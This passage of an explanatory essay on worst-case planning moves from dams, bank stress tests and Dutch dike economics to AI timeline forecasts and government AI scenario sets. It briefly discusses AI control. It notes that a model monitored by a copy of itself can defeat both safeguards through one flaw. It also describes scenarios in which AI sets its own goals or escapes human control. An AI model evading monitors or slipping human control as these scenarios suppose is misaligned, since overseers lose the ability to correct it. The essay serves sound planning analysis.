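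Critics doubt that anybody can know the maximum. Air can hold only so much water at a given temperature, but nobody has a comparable limit for how efficiently a storm turns that water into rain or how long it can stay in one place. Hydrologists therefore estimate these from recorded storms, and a century of records may not include the worst. In 1999 the Greek hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis re-examined the rainfall data behind one widely used statistical method of estimating the maximum. He found no sign of an upper limit in the data, and calculated that the supposed maximum was roughly a 60,000-year event. A country with thousands of dams should expect such a rainfall somewhere.

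The method can be defended because a spillway designer needs a number, and extrapolating from 100 years of river records to a 100,000-year flood is not obviously more reliable than adjusting real storms. In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies recommended keeping the probable maximum precipitation but defining it as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year. Designers would still get a single figure, but they would no longer have to assume that nothing worse could happen. The committee also wanted estimates to account for climate change, because warmer air can hold more water and the old maximum may be too low.

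### Banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks every year against an imaginary recession. It writes the scenario and uses its own models, with data from the banks, to estimate how each would fare. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a severe version that begins when investors suddenly become less willing to take risks. Share prices fall by about 58 percent within three quarters. Unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027, house prices fall by 30 percent, and Japan, Britain and the euro area also go into recession.

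The Federal Reserve states repeatedly that its severe scenario is not a forecast. It publishes a separate baseline scenario, close to the average of private forecasts, in which unemployment never rises above 4.6 percent. The Fed sets the severe scenario using written rules it calls guides. Under current conditions, one guide requires unemployment to reach at least 10 percent. Another requires a larger fall in share prices if they have recently risen a lot, which makes the test harder in a boom, when banks tend to be overconfident. Other guides give a range, such as a fall of 30 to 45 percent in commercial property prices, and for 2026 the Fed generally chose values near the upper third.

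The Fed measures its worst case mainly against the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The foreign recessions in its scenario, for example, depart from the baseline by about as much as foreign economies did in that crisis. The Fed has a detailed local record of a disaster, which the designers of Fukushima lacked. But it could make the same mistake they did, because the next crisis may not look like the worst one on record.

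To pass the test, a bank must keep enough capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Supervisors divide a bank's highest-quality capital by its assets, weighted for risk, to get the common equity tier 1 ratio, which must stay above 4.5 percent throughout the hypothetical recession. In normal times banks need a higher ratio, so that they can absorb losses without falling below that level. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) adds a stress buffer of at least 2.5 percentage points, which depends partly on the test, and at least 1 further point for the largest, most interconnected banks. Those banks therefore need at least 8 percent in normal times, and other large banks need at least 7 percent.

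All 32 banks passed the Fed's stress test in 2026. In the scenario, they lost $708 billion in total and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, according to The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026). American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* reported that the decline was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020 and that no bank came within 2 percentage points of the minimum.

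A good result can mean that the banks are stronger or that the hypothetical recession was milder. The Asian Banker favored the second explanation, attributing the small decline to higher interest rates in the scenario, which outweighed growing loan losses. Figures that the Federal Reserve (2026) published with the results show how the severe scenario changed in a year.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
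| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in real GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Lowest yield on 10-year government bonds | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Commercial property did worse in the 2026 test, but most of the other figures in the table were milder, so a bank that passed both tests has not necessarily become safer.

A bank's stress test, like a reactor's design basis, is only the first of several safeguards. If a real recession is worse than the scenario, the bank can use up its buffer, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses. If its capital runs out, the authorities can take it over. The largest banks also have to file plans for how they could fail without bringing down others.

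Critics often say that banks learn to pass this particular test. The Fed published its draft of the 2026 scenario and took comments until 1 December 2025, then tested the banks on their balance sheets of 31 December. A bank that read the draft had at least a month to sell the loans that would do worst. It had less chance to rearrange its trading positions, which the Fed measured as of 17 October. Selling risky loans is often good, but if every bank moves into assets that lose little in the scenario, they will all be in trouble together when a different crisis comes.

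The scenarios of 2025 and 2026 are both deep recessions in which interest rates fall. A bank could do very well in such a recession and still be badly exposed to rising rates. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds and helped set off a run by its depositors. The bank was not yet part of the Fed's annual test, so its failure does not show that the test went wrong.

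The Fed made a similar argument in 2019 for not publishing its models in full, but it now puts more weight on openness. In its 2026 scenario document, the Fed lists predictability and transparency as goals, and it invited the public to comment on both the scenario and the models behind it. This is reasonable for a regulator whose test helps determine how much capital a company must hold by law. The guides still leave some room for surprise, because the Fed can choose within the ranges and the severity changes with the economy. Banks with large trading businesses also face a separate market shock, and some have to survive the default of their largest trading partner.

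Narrower ranges and advance publication address banks' complaint that the test is arbitrary better than they address the worry that banks will prepare for only one recession, because they make the scenario easier to anticipate. The Fed could reduce this problem and keep much of the openness by publishing its rules for severity but withholding the specific scenario until after the date on which it measures balance sheets.

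### What carries over to AI

Dam engineers can base a worst case on a physical limit, the amount of water air can hold, and bank supervisors can base one on a past event, such as what happened to mortgages in 2008. AI planners have very little evidence of either kind. Supplies of chips and electricity limit how many copies of a system a company can run, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a single system could do. An AI planner who relied on the record of harm from today's systems would repeat the Fukushima designers' mistake of trusting the historical record, and would have a much shorter record to work from.

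AI planners also lack models for estimating the losses a bad event would cause. The Fed can estimate how many borrowers would default if unemployment reached 10 percent because it has data on past defaults. No one can estimate with similar confidence how many more break-ins would succeed if the time horizon of the best systems went from 12 hours to a month. A planner can therefore choose a severe capability level without knowing how it would affect a hospital network.

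The rules about responsibility and proof are much easier to borrow. Suppose an AI company wants to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained AI system) from theft, and assumes that within 18 months outsiders will have systems that can find unknown flaws in its network. Someone should be responsible for that assumption, with the power to change it and to order cheap interim measures while experts argue over the details. In Japan before 2011, it was not fully clear which body could issue binding instructions on a safety problem. Because the company pays for its own security, it has a reason to prefer a mild assumption, so someone outside the company should be able to overrule it.

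Next, the company needs a pass-or-fail test. It might hire skilled attackers and pass only if they fail to copy the weights within four weeks. The systems it is worried about do not exist yet, so the attackers could get advantages to compensate, such as the network's source code or an employee's password. This is a crude substitute for those systems, but it at least gives the company a test it can fail. The company should know in advance how severe the test will be, but not which route the attackers will take. If it knew the route, it might guard only that one.

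For events worse than the planning assumption, the American nuclear rule is the most useful model, because it starts by assuming that a function has been lost and does not need a probability. The company could assume that its monitoring has stopped working and an intruder has an administrator's access, then show how staff would notice, cut the connections and restore a clean system. It should also look for single failures that could defeat several safeguards at once, as the flooded basement did. For example, if it uses one AI model to do the work and a copy of the same model to watch for misbehaviour, one flaw could defeat both.

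A plan for events that exceed the worst case helps less when the harm is permanent. Operators can bring in pumps after a flood, and a government can recapitalise a bank, but a company cannot recall model weights once thieves have copied them. The company has to rely mainly on preventing such losses, so it should assume a more severe worst case from the start and leave a wider margin above it.

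## Setting the assumption from probabilities and costs

How severe a worst case planners should assume depends on how much worse it is to prepare too little than too much. If they can quantify that difference and have a forecast with probabilities, they can calculate the level to plan for. In 2011, SPI-M wanted all British pandemic planning to work roughly this way, and noted that the health department already weighed costs against benefits when deciding how many antivirals to stockpile.

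The best argument for doing the calculation is that planners already make this judgement implicitly. The hospital that staffs for 60 patients accepts a 5 percent chance of more. Its manager has in effect decided that each patient beyond capacity costs 19 times as much as each unused place. If she believes the ratio is 4 or 400, she should staff for a different number. Writing the ratio down lets other people dispute it and lets forecasters revise the probabilities without reopening the argument about costs.

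### The percentile rule

Suppose that each patient beyond the planned number costs the hospital Cu, and each place that nobody uses costs Co. Let F be the chance that the number of patients stays within the planned level. If the manager adds one more place, there is a probability of 1 − F that a patient will need it, which saves Cu, and a probability of F that it stands empty, which wastes Co. She should keep adding places until the expected saving has fallen to the expected waste:

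(1 − F) × Cu = F × Co, which gives F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

She should therefore plan for the level that events will stay below with probability Cu/(Cu + Co). If a shortfall costs nine times as much as an excess, that probability is 9/10, so she should plan for the 90th percentile of the forecast. If the two cost the same, she should plan for the median. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

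When the planning assumption is an arrival date, the dangerous case is an early arrival. Suppose an agency is preparing safeguards against a future AI system. Each month that the system is here before the safeguards are ready costs Cu, and each month that the safeguards are ready before the system arrives costs Co. Finishing a month sooner saves Cu if the system would have arrived by then and adds Co if it would not, so the agency should bring its date forward until the chance of an earlier arrival falls to Co/(Cu + Co). If Cu is nine times Co, that date is the 10th percentile of the arrival forecast. An agency that used the 90th percentile by mistake would have a 90% chance of finishing after the system arrived.

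### Break-even probability

Many decisions are about whether to act at all. A measure that costs C and would avert a share e of a loss L pays for itself, on average, if the probability of the loss is above C/(e × L). A £20 million preparation that would avert all of a £1 billion loss pays for itself if the probability is above 2 percent. If it would avert only half the loss, the break-even probability is 4 percent. If it would avert one hundredth, the break-even probability is 200 percent, so the preparation would lose money even if the disaster were certain.

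The probability has to cover the same period as the cost. If the £20 million buys ten years of protection, 2 percent is the chance over all ten years, or about 0.2 percent a year. The probability should also count only disasters in which the measure would work.

### Van Dantzig's dikes

On 1 February 1953 the sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood recorded at each place, and this flood was far higher than any of those. The government appointed a Delta Commission, which enlisted the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam to help work out how high the new dikes should be.

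Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, started from the finding that the tide records showed no upper limit on flood height. In the type of storm that caused the worst floods, the chance of the water reaching a given height halved with each extra 25 centimetres or so. Every dike therefore had some chance of failing, and the question was how high to build.

He looked for the height that minimised the cost of the dike plus the expected losses from floods. In his simplest version, raising the dike by X metres costs a fixed sum plus k for each metre. The yearly chance of a flood falls from p to p × e^(−aX), where e is the mathematical constant and a measures how quickly high water becomes rarer. A flood that tops the dike destroys everything behind it, worth V. To cover such losses for ever at an interest rate r, the country would have to set aside p × V × e^(−aX)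 / r. The total is lowest where one more metre costs as much as it takes off this fund:

k = a × p × V × e^(−aX) / r, which gives X = (1/a) × ln(a × p × V / (r × k))

The percentile rule comes from the same kind of reasoning, but it assumes that losses grow with each unit of shortfall. In Van Dantzig's model, a flood does the same damage whether it tops the dike by a centimetre or a metre.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, large errors in its inputs, or large disagreements between experts about them, have small effects on the result. With Van Dantzig's most cautious values, which include 10 billion guilders of property and 42 million guilders per metre of dike, the simple version gives a rise of about 1.8 metres. If the property were worth ten times as much, or a flood were ten times as likely, the recommended rise would increase by only 0.9 metres, at an extra cost of about 37 million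 guilders.

His fuller model allowed for economic growth and for the land slowly sinking. With every uncertain input set to its worst reasonable value, the model gave a dike height of 6.73 metres above the reference level, compared with the existing 4.25. He thought it rather pessimistic to assume the worst for every input at once, and considered roughly 6 metres safe enough.

Van Dantzig could not find a satisfactory price for human lives. Any sum that seemed acceptable as a general norm would have added very little to the height of the dikes. He instead doubled the value of the property to cover lives, social disruption and everything else he could not measure, and wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor. He also doubted whether the expected loss was the right thing to minimise. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses,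 but a country has few risks comparable to losing its most populous province.

The Delta Commission's calculation for Central Holland led to a standard of one flood in 10,000 years. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, describes how the commission then set standards for the rest of the coast by scaling them to the damage a flood could do in each area. Unlike the original calculation, this ignored the cost of the dikes. When Kind redid the full calculation for the whole country, many coastal standards looked relatively high, while raising those along the Rhine and the Meuse was worthwhile. In 2008 a second Delta Committee had recommended a tenfold increase everywhere, also without comparing costs and benefits, and Kind found no support for it.

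Van Dantzig's formula was also flawed, because it returned to the same flood probability after every round of building. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called this solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, he argued that the expected yearly loss should stay within fixed bounds instead. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the tolerable chance of a flood halves. If twice as many hospitals come to depend on an AI system, a chance of failure that was acceptable before may be too high.

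Kind's standards also allow for lead time. Large dike works in the Netherlands take about 20 years, so he proposed a legal standard that a dike would stop meeting roughly 20 years before its risk became intolerable. Missing the standard would mean that it was time to start planning a higher dike, not that the current one was unsafe.

### What the current AI forecasts are about

To use the rule for AI, planners need a forecast of the event they are preparing for. The prominent forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

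The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports two more dates from the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024.

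| Source | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI on the market outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
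| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | Every occupation could be automated | Median 2098 |

Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for questions that include a robotics test. Metaculus has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" general AI, each with its own criteria.

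Averaging these dates would be a mistake because they describe different events and rest on different conditions. The midpoint of 2027 and 2050 is around 2038, but no forecaster has predicted anything specific for that year. A system that replaced every researcher at one company in 2027 would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria until customers could buy it at a tolerable price. The Institute's date also leaves out its 20 percent chance of no agreement before 2100. Including that chance puts the overall median somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

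Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35 percent chance before 2028 to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is not very different from the Institute's general intelligence. The Institute's figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 (25 percent of 80 percent). Some of the gap may arise because the Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast.

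That evidence was METR's 5 November report on the AI company Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and estimated that AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies show AI managing much shorter tasks than the fast forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing.

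The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same forecasters, reported little change. At that point, even their most aggressive model put the probability of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report below 4 percent. A planner who revised every plan each quarter to match their median would complete very few of them.

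The percentile rule makes a plan less sensitive to some of these disputes. Suppose a company wants to protect its model weights before an AI researcher of this kind exists, and thinks being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early. It should then plan for the 10th percentile of the arrival date. If the AI Futures Project is right that 2027 is the likely year, that percentile falls no later than 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the group has gone too far and puts 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", so his 10th percentile is no later than 2027 either. They disagree about whether the event is more likely than not, but the company can plan for the same year whichever it believes. If it thought Naam's evidence brought the chance for 2027 below 10 percent, it would have more time.

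An employment ministry has more reason to use the Forecasting Research Institute's event, because workers lose their jobs to systems that employers can afford to buy. If the ministry thinks being ready a month late is four times as bad as being ready a month early, it should plan for the date by which the event has a 20 percent chance of happening, about 2039. If it thinks being late is nine times as bad, the date would be sooner.

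The weights company may be unable to meet its date. If its new security takes 18 months and it starts in November 2026, it will finish in May 2028. It then has to work out which interim steps it could take by 2027, such as cutting the number of staff who can access the weights, and whether each step passes its own break-even test.

The percentile rule may also be wrong for the kind of loss the company faces. If a single theft does all the damage, finishing a day after it is as bad as finishing a year after it, and Van Dantzig's version fits better. The company should bring its finishing date forward by another month as long as the chance of a theft in that month, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the extra cost. With a £1 billion loss and a 3 percent chance, it should pay up to £30 million to finish a month earlier.

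### When experts disagree about the probability

AI planners have mostly opinions to work from, whereas Van Dantzig had about 50 years of tide records. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. About half gave less than 10 percent and about a quarter gave at least 25 percent, according to Portfolio. For narrower events, such as a theft of weights that leads to a major attack, serious people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. An official who multiplied one of these estimates by a loss in pounds would get a precise figure that meant very little.

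But the official may be able to decide without settling on a probability. She can work out the break-even probability first, then check whether any credible estimate falls below it. Suppose three experts put the chance of a £1 billion loss at 0.1, 3 and 20 percent. A £200,000 programme of drills that would avert a quarter of the loss breaks even at 0.08 percent, so all three should support it. The £20 million preparation breaks even at 2 percent, so the expert who said 0.1 percent has good reason to object.

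This works well for cheap measures but badly for expensive ones, which are what people argue about. It also depends on who counts as credible, since an official who leaves out the lowest estimate can justify almost any measure. Experts may also disagree as much about how well a measure works as about the risk. Dutch engineers knew roughly how much safety another metre of dike would add, but nobody has a comparable figure for another £1 million of network security.

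### Losses with no clear upper limit

The calculation can also fail if very large losses are not rare enough. Suppose a £1 billion loss has a 1 percent chance, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it five times less likely. The £1 billion case adds £10 million to the expected loss, the £10 billion case £20 million, the £100 billion case £40 million and the £1 trillion case £80 million. The total depends mostly on the largest disaster the planner includes, which is the one she knows least about. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

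The economist Martin Weitzman made a version of this argument about climate change in 2009. Under his assumptions, as warming gets more extreme, its probability falls so slowly relative to the rise in harm that the expected loss is infinite, and society should in theory give up almost everything to reduce it. William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including that the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the expected loss is finite if the harm has a ceiling, and that there are other possible catastrophes, so society cannot give up almost everything to reduce the risk of each one.

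Van Dantzig had already sketched a ceiling on losses. In his diagram, the loss jumps at the point where the country no longer has the resources to reclaim its flooded land, then levels off where national existence becomes impossible. A ceiling makes the sum finite, but someone still has to set its level, and when the distribution of losses is heavy-tailed, the answer depends largely on that choice.

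Often the planner can avoid the problem by asking which disasters a measure would help with. A team that investigates AI-assisted fraud would do nothing about a £1 trillion catastrophe, so the planner should leave the catastrophe out of the case for the team. This does not work for a measure meant to prevent the catastrophe itself, where it is probably better to choose a tolerable probability of it directly, as SPI-M suggested for pandemics, and look for the cheapest way to get below that.

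### The asymmetry of costs

People who want governments to prepare for transformative AI to arrive early often argue that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may be in chaos. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s has merely paid early for skilled staff and ways of testing AI systems, which are useful anyway.

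However, money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, make it harder to release open-source models, and severely limit defensive uses of AI. It can also put people off research, and nobody can count the inventions they would have made. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so planners tend to underrate them. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument for precaution, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending, because someone can always defend spending more by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

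The warning is right about the argument as people usually make it, which leaves one side of the comparison vague. The percentile rule is harder to abuse because it also requires a figure for Co. Planners also have to judge each extra pound by the additional loss it averts. If the first £20 million averts half of a £1 billion loss and the next £20 million averts a further tenth, the break-even probability is 4 percent for the first £20 million and 20 percent for the second. Ten departments cannot each claim to avert the same £1 billion loss. A determined advocate can still make up a small Co, but other people can then challenge the figure.

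The ratio also differs from one measure to another. Sarma and colleagues themselves accept the asymmetry for security, where they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Investigators trained a year too early can work on ordinary cybercrime in the meantime, so a government might put the ratio for training them at 9 to 1 and plan for the 10th percentile of its forecast. A ban on publishing powerful models would block useful research for every month it came too early. If the government thought imposing the ban a month early would do as much harm as imposing it a month late, it should time the ban for the median of the same forecast.

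## Planning with several scenarios and no probabilities

Planners need a forecast to use the percentile rule, and they need to know which future would be the worst to use a single worst case. With AI, they may have neither. Suppose a government wants to protect its hospitals from AI-assisted attacks. If two American companies control all the powerful systems, it can ask them to watch for misuse, and its main fear is that they will cut off its access. If dozens of companies publish equally powerful models for anyone to download, it has nobody to ask, and its main fear is criminals. Neither future is a milder version of the other, so a government that treats one as the worst case and prepares only for it will do badly in the other, much as Britain's contact tracers did in 2020.

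A single probability also hides disagreement. Suppose one expert gives a 5 percent chance that AI will beat human experts at nearly everything by 2030, because she thinks developers are running out of good training data. Another says 60 percent, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. The average, 32.5 percent, leaves out their reasons, which a planner could use to decide what evidence to look for. Writing a scenario for each expert's account would preserve those reasons.

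Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND based a method on objections like these in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Their idea of deep uncertainty also covers cases where people cannot agree on how to value the outcomes. In their method, analysts start with a proposed strategy, run it through a very large number of computer-generated futures and find out where it fails, whereas they would usually settle on a forecast and then look for the best action. People who will never agree on a forecast may still agree that a strategy fails in too many of those futures.

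The three also distrusted small sets of handwritten scenarios, because any choice of four or five is somewhat arbitrary. AI planners still mostly write such sets, because the computer method needs a working model of how AI develops and spreads, and nobody has a good one.

The Government Office for Science also recommends using scenarios under deep uncertainty, but it goes too far in claiming that more data cannot resolve such uncertainty. It rewrote its own scenarios in 2026 because the evidence had changed so much in three years.

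### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how civil servants built the first set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. They began with 27 important and uncertain factors, such as whether AI would improve itself, who would own it and how much global conflict there would be. They grouped these into five broad uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.

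For each uncertainty, the civil servants wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of general AI sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world. The civil servants admitted that two outcomes per uncertainty were unrealistically few, but the simplification kept the five uncertainties to 32 combinations.

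They then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, looking for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. For example, if the experts decided that very open access could not occur with very safe AI, they would drop all eight combinations containing both, whatever happened to capability, use and geopolitics. This left 13 combinations. The experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting enough, and the civil servants turned these into stories, putting back the detail and the intermediate outcomes.

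The five scenarios also left out any largely benign future. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios included no new British policies. A research company then discussed the scenarios with members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, as might be expected given the choice of scenarios.

### The 2026 edition

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, which brought the total to six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six and arranged the scenarios along three paths for AI capability. Progress slows in the first two scenarios, continues in the next two and accelerates sharply in the last.

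| | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the lowest plausible outcome for 2030, but it can still be a big change. A capability score of 1 means AI is substantially more capable than in 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means people and businesses use it regularly.

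By comparing scenarios on the same path, planners can see what matters besides capability. AI is equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep pace with AI-assisted attackers. In Open Frontier, freely available models have nearly caught up with the best private ones, criminal groups can automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers are generally ahead.

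Five scenarios still cover very little of the possible range. Six scales with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, and some important ones are missing. For example, no scenario combines a capability score above 1 with an adoption score below 4. The civil servants acknowledge that they generally assumed better AI would lead to more use of it, and that law, culture or limited access might prevent this. Take-Off has a similar problem because it combines the highest capability with the lowest security. If a plan fails there, planners cannot easily tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because people had lost control of it.

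### The health department's three scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) adapted the scenarios for its own use, and the Government Office for Science published the result as a case study. DHSC assumed high AI capability in every scenario. It thought the remaining question for health and social care was how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI. It redefined other uncertainties to match. For example, it expanded global cooperation to include whether the country builds its own AI or buys it.

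DHSC kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future so that the scenarios would put the health system under more strain. It asked the same questions of all three, on topics such as patients' experience, staffing and inequality. Then it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing.

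The choice avoids a lot of argument about how capable AI will become. A health department has almost no influence over that but a great deal over how hospitals use AI, so it makes sense to spend the time on hospitals. The choice also means that nobody can dismiss Take-Off by saying that AI will never get that far.

But DHSC can no longer test what happens if AI falls short. Suppose it decided to train fewer radiologists because AI would read most scans by 2030. The decision might look sensible in all three scenarios. But in Slow Burn, AI still sometimes needs people to step in, and public opposition discourages its use in healthcare, so patients could wait months for a result. A health service has to prepare for attacks and also count on AI to save money, and assuming high capability is cautious for the first purpose but optimistic for the second.

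Dropping Open Frontier also left DHSC with no scenario in which anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, a gap that has little to do with capability. The three remaining scenarios score 3, 1 and 2 for distribution and access, so none covers a hospital or a criminal gang running such a model on its own computers. DHSC could fix most of this with little effort by testing any plan that relies on AI's benefits against Slow Burn, and its cybersecurity plans against Open Frontier.

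### What other scenario sets vary

Other organisations have built AI scenarios without probabilities, and these scenarios differ mainly in what they allow to change. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, varies only what AI can do. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a five-point scale where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3. Each scenario has two variants with a different mix of abilities, such as "Forgetful AI", in which rapid progress continues but AI remains poor at learning and remembering.

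Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four scenarios. They discuss how regulation, public opinion and adoption affect the speed of progress, but do not vary them between scenarios. A ministry that uses these scenarios gets capability assumptions but has to supply its own deployment assumptions. The work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

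The OECD and British scenarios differ on how little AI might progress. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues think AI in 2030 could plausibly be about as capable as it was in 2025, while the Government Office for Science has no scenario in which progress stops. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres because it expects better AI to create demand for them could therefore have a plan that works in all five British scenarios but fails in the first OECD one.

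*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents scenarios that vary in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. CFG warns that it has not defined these two dimensions precisely and that the position of each scenario is approximate. Each scenario branches into two possible endings.

The CFG scenarios also put dates on events, so readers can start checking them early. In the Plateau scenario, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, and by 2027 the most important work has moved to smaller, cheaper models. But according to the Government Office for Science, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A plateau could still come later, but a planner who uses this scenario should at least push back its dates.

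The Canadian exercise was about national security. On 26 March 2025, about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop organised by the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. This gave 30 combinations, from which they chose five.

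In one of the five scenarios, AI progress stalls. In another, AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society has become dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. Two or more rivals control it in one scenario, a single actor controls it in another, and nobody controls it in the third. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They mostly did not vary how fast businesses and governments adopt AI, although they list adoption speed among the variables that readers could add.

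They also left out AI that is roughly as capable as people, reasoning that companies could run many fast copies of it and would soon reach superintelligence. This may be right, but it makes the set of scenarios depend on a theory about how AI develops. An official who thinks AI could stay at human level for ten years would find no scenario for that here, and would do better with Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy.

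### Planning without likelihoods

People who are given five scenarios and no likelihoods may treat them as equally likely. Their estimates then depend on how the future is divided into scenarios. AI overtakes people at nearly all cognitive tasks in one of the five British scenarios, one of the four OECD scenarios and three of the five Canadian ones. An official who counted scenarios would put the chance of roughly the same event at 20, 25 or 60 percent, depending on which report she had read. If the British report had split its Take-Off scenario in two, she would have raised her estimate from 20 to 33 percent without learning anything about AI.

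Planners may also choose the scenario that suits them. A minister who has promised that AI will pay for better public services will be drawn to Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and employment stays stable. Because the scenarios have no probabilities, he can't see from them that his choice is optimistic. A forecast would at least give his critics a number to quote. The Government Office for Science rightly asks departments to test their plans against every scenario, but DHSC left out two of the five in the case study published as an example.

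These scenario sets still rely on some judgments of likelihood. The British civil servants had to judge which combinations were implausible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely and human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but include both. They also make a reasonable argument from probability, that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare.

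Planners can also use the break-even test when a measure helps in only one scenario. If a £50 million reserve of trained staff would save £1 billion in Take-Off and nothing in the other four scenarios, officials only have to decide whether the probability of Take-Off is above 5 percent. They can leave out probabilities while they look for weaknesses in a plan, and estimate a rough likelihood when they have to decide whether to fund a measure.

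### Who chooses the set

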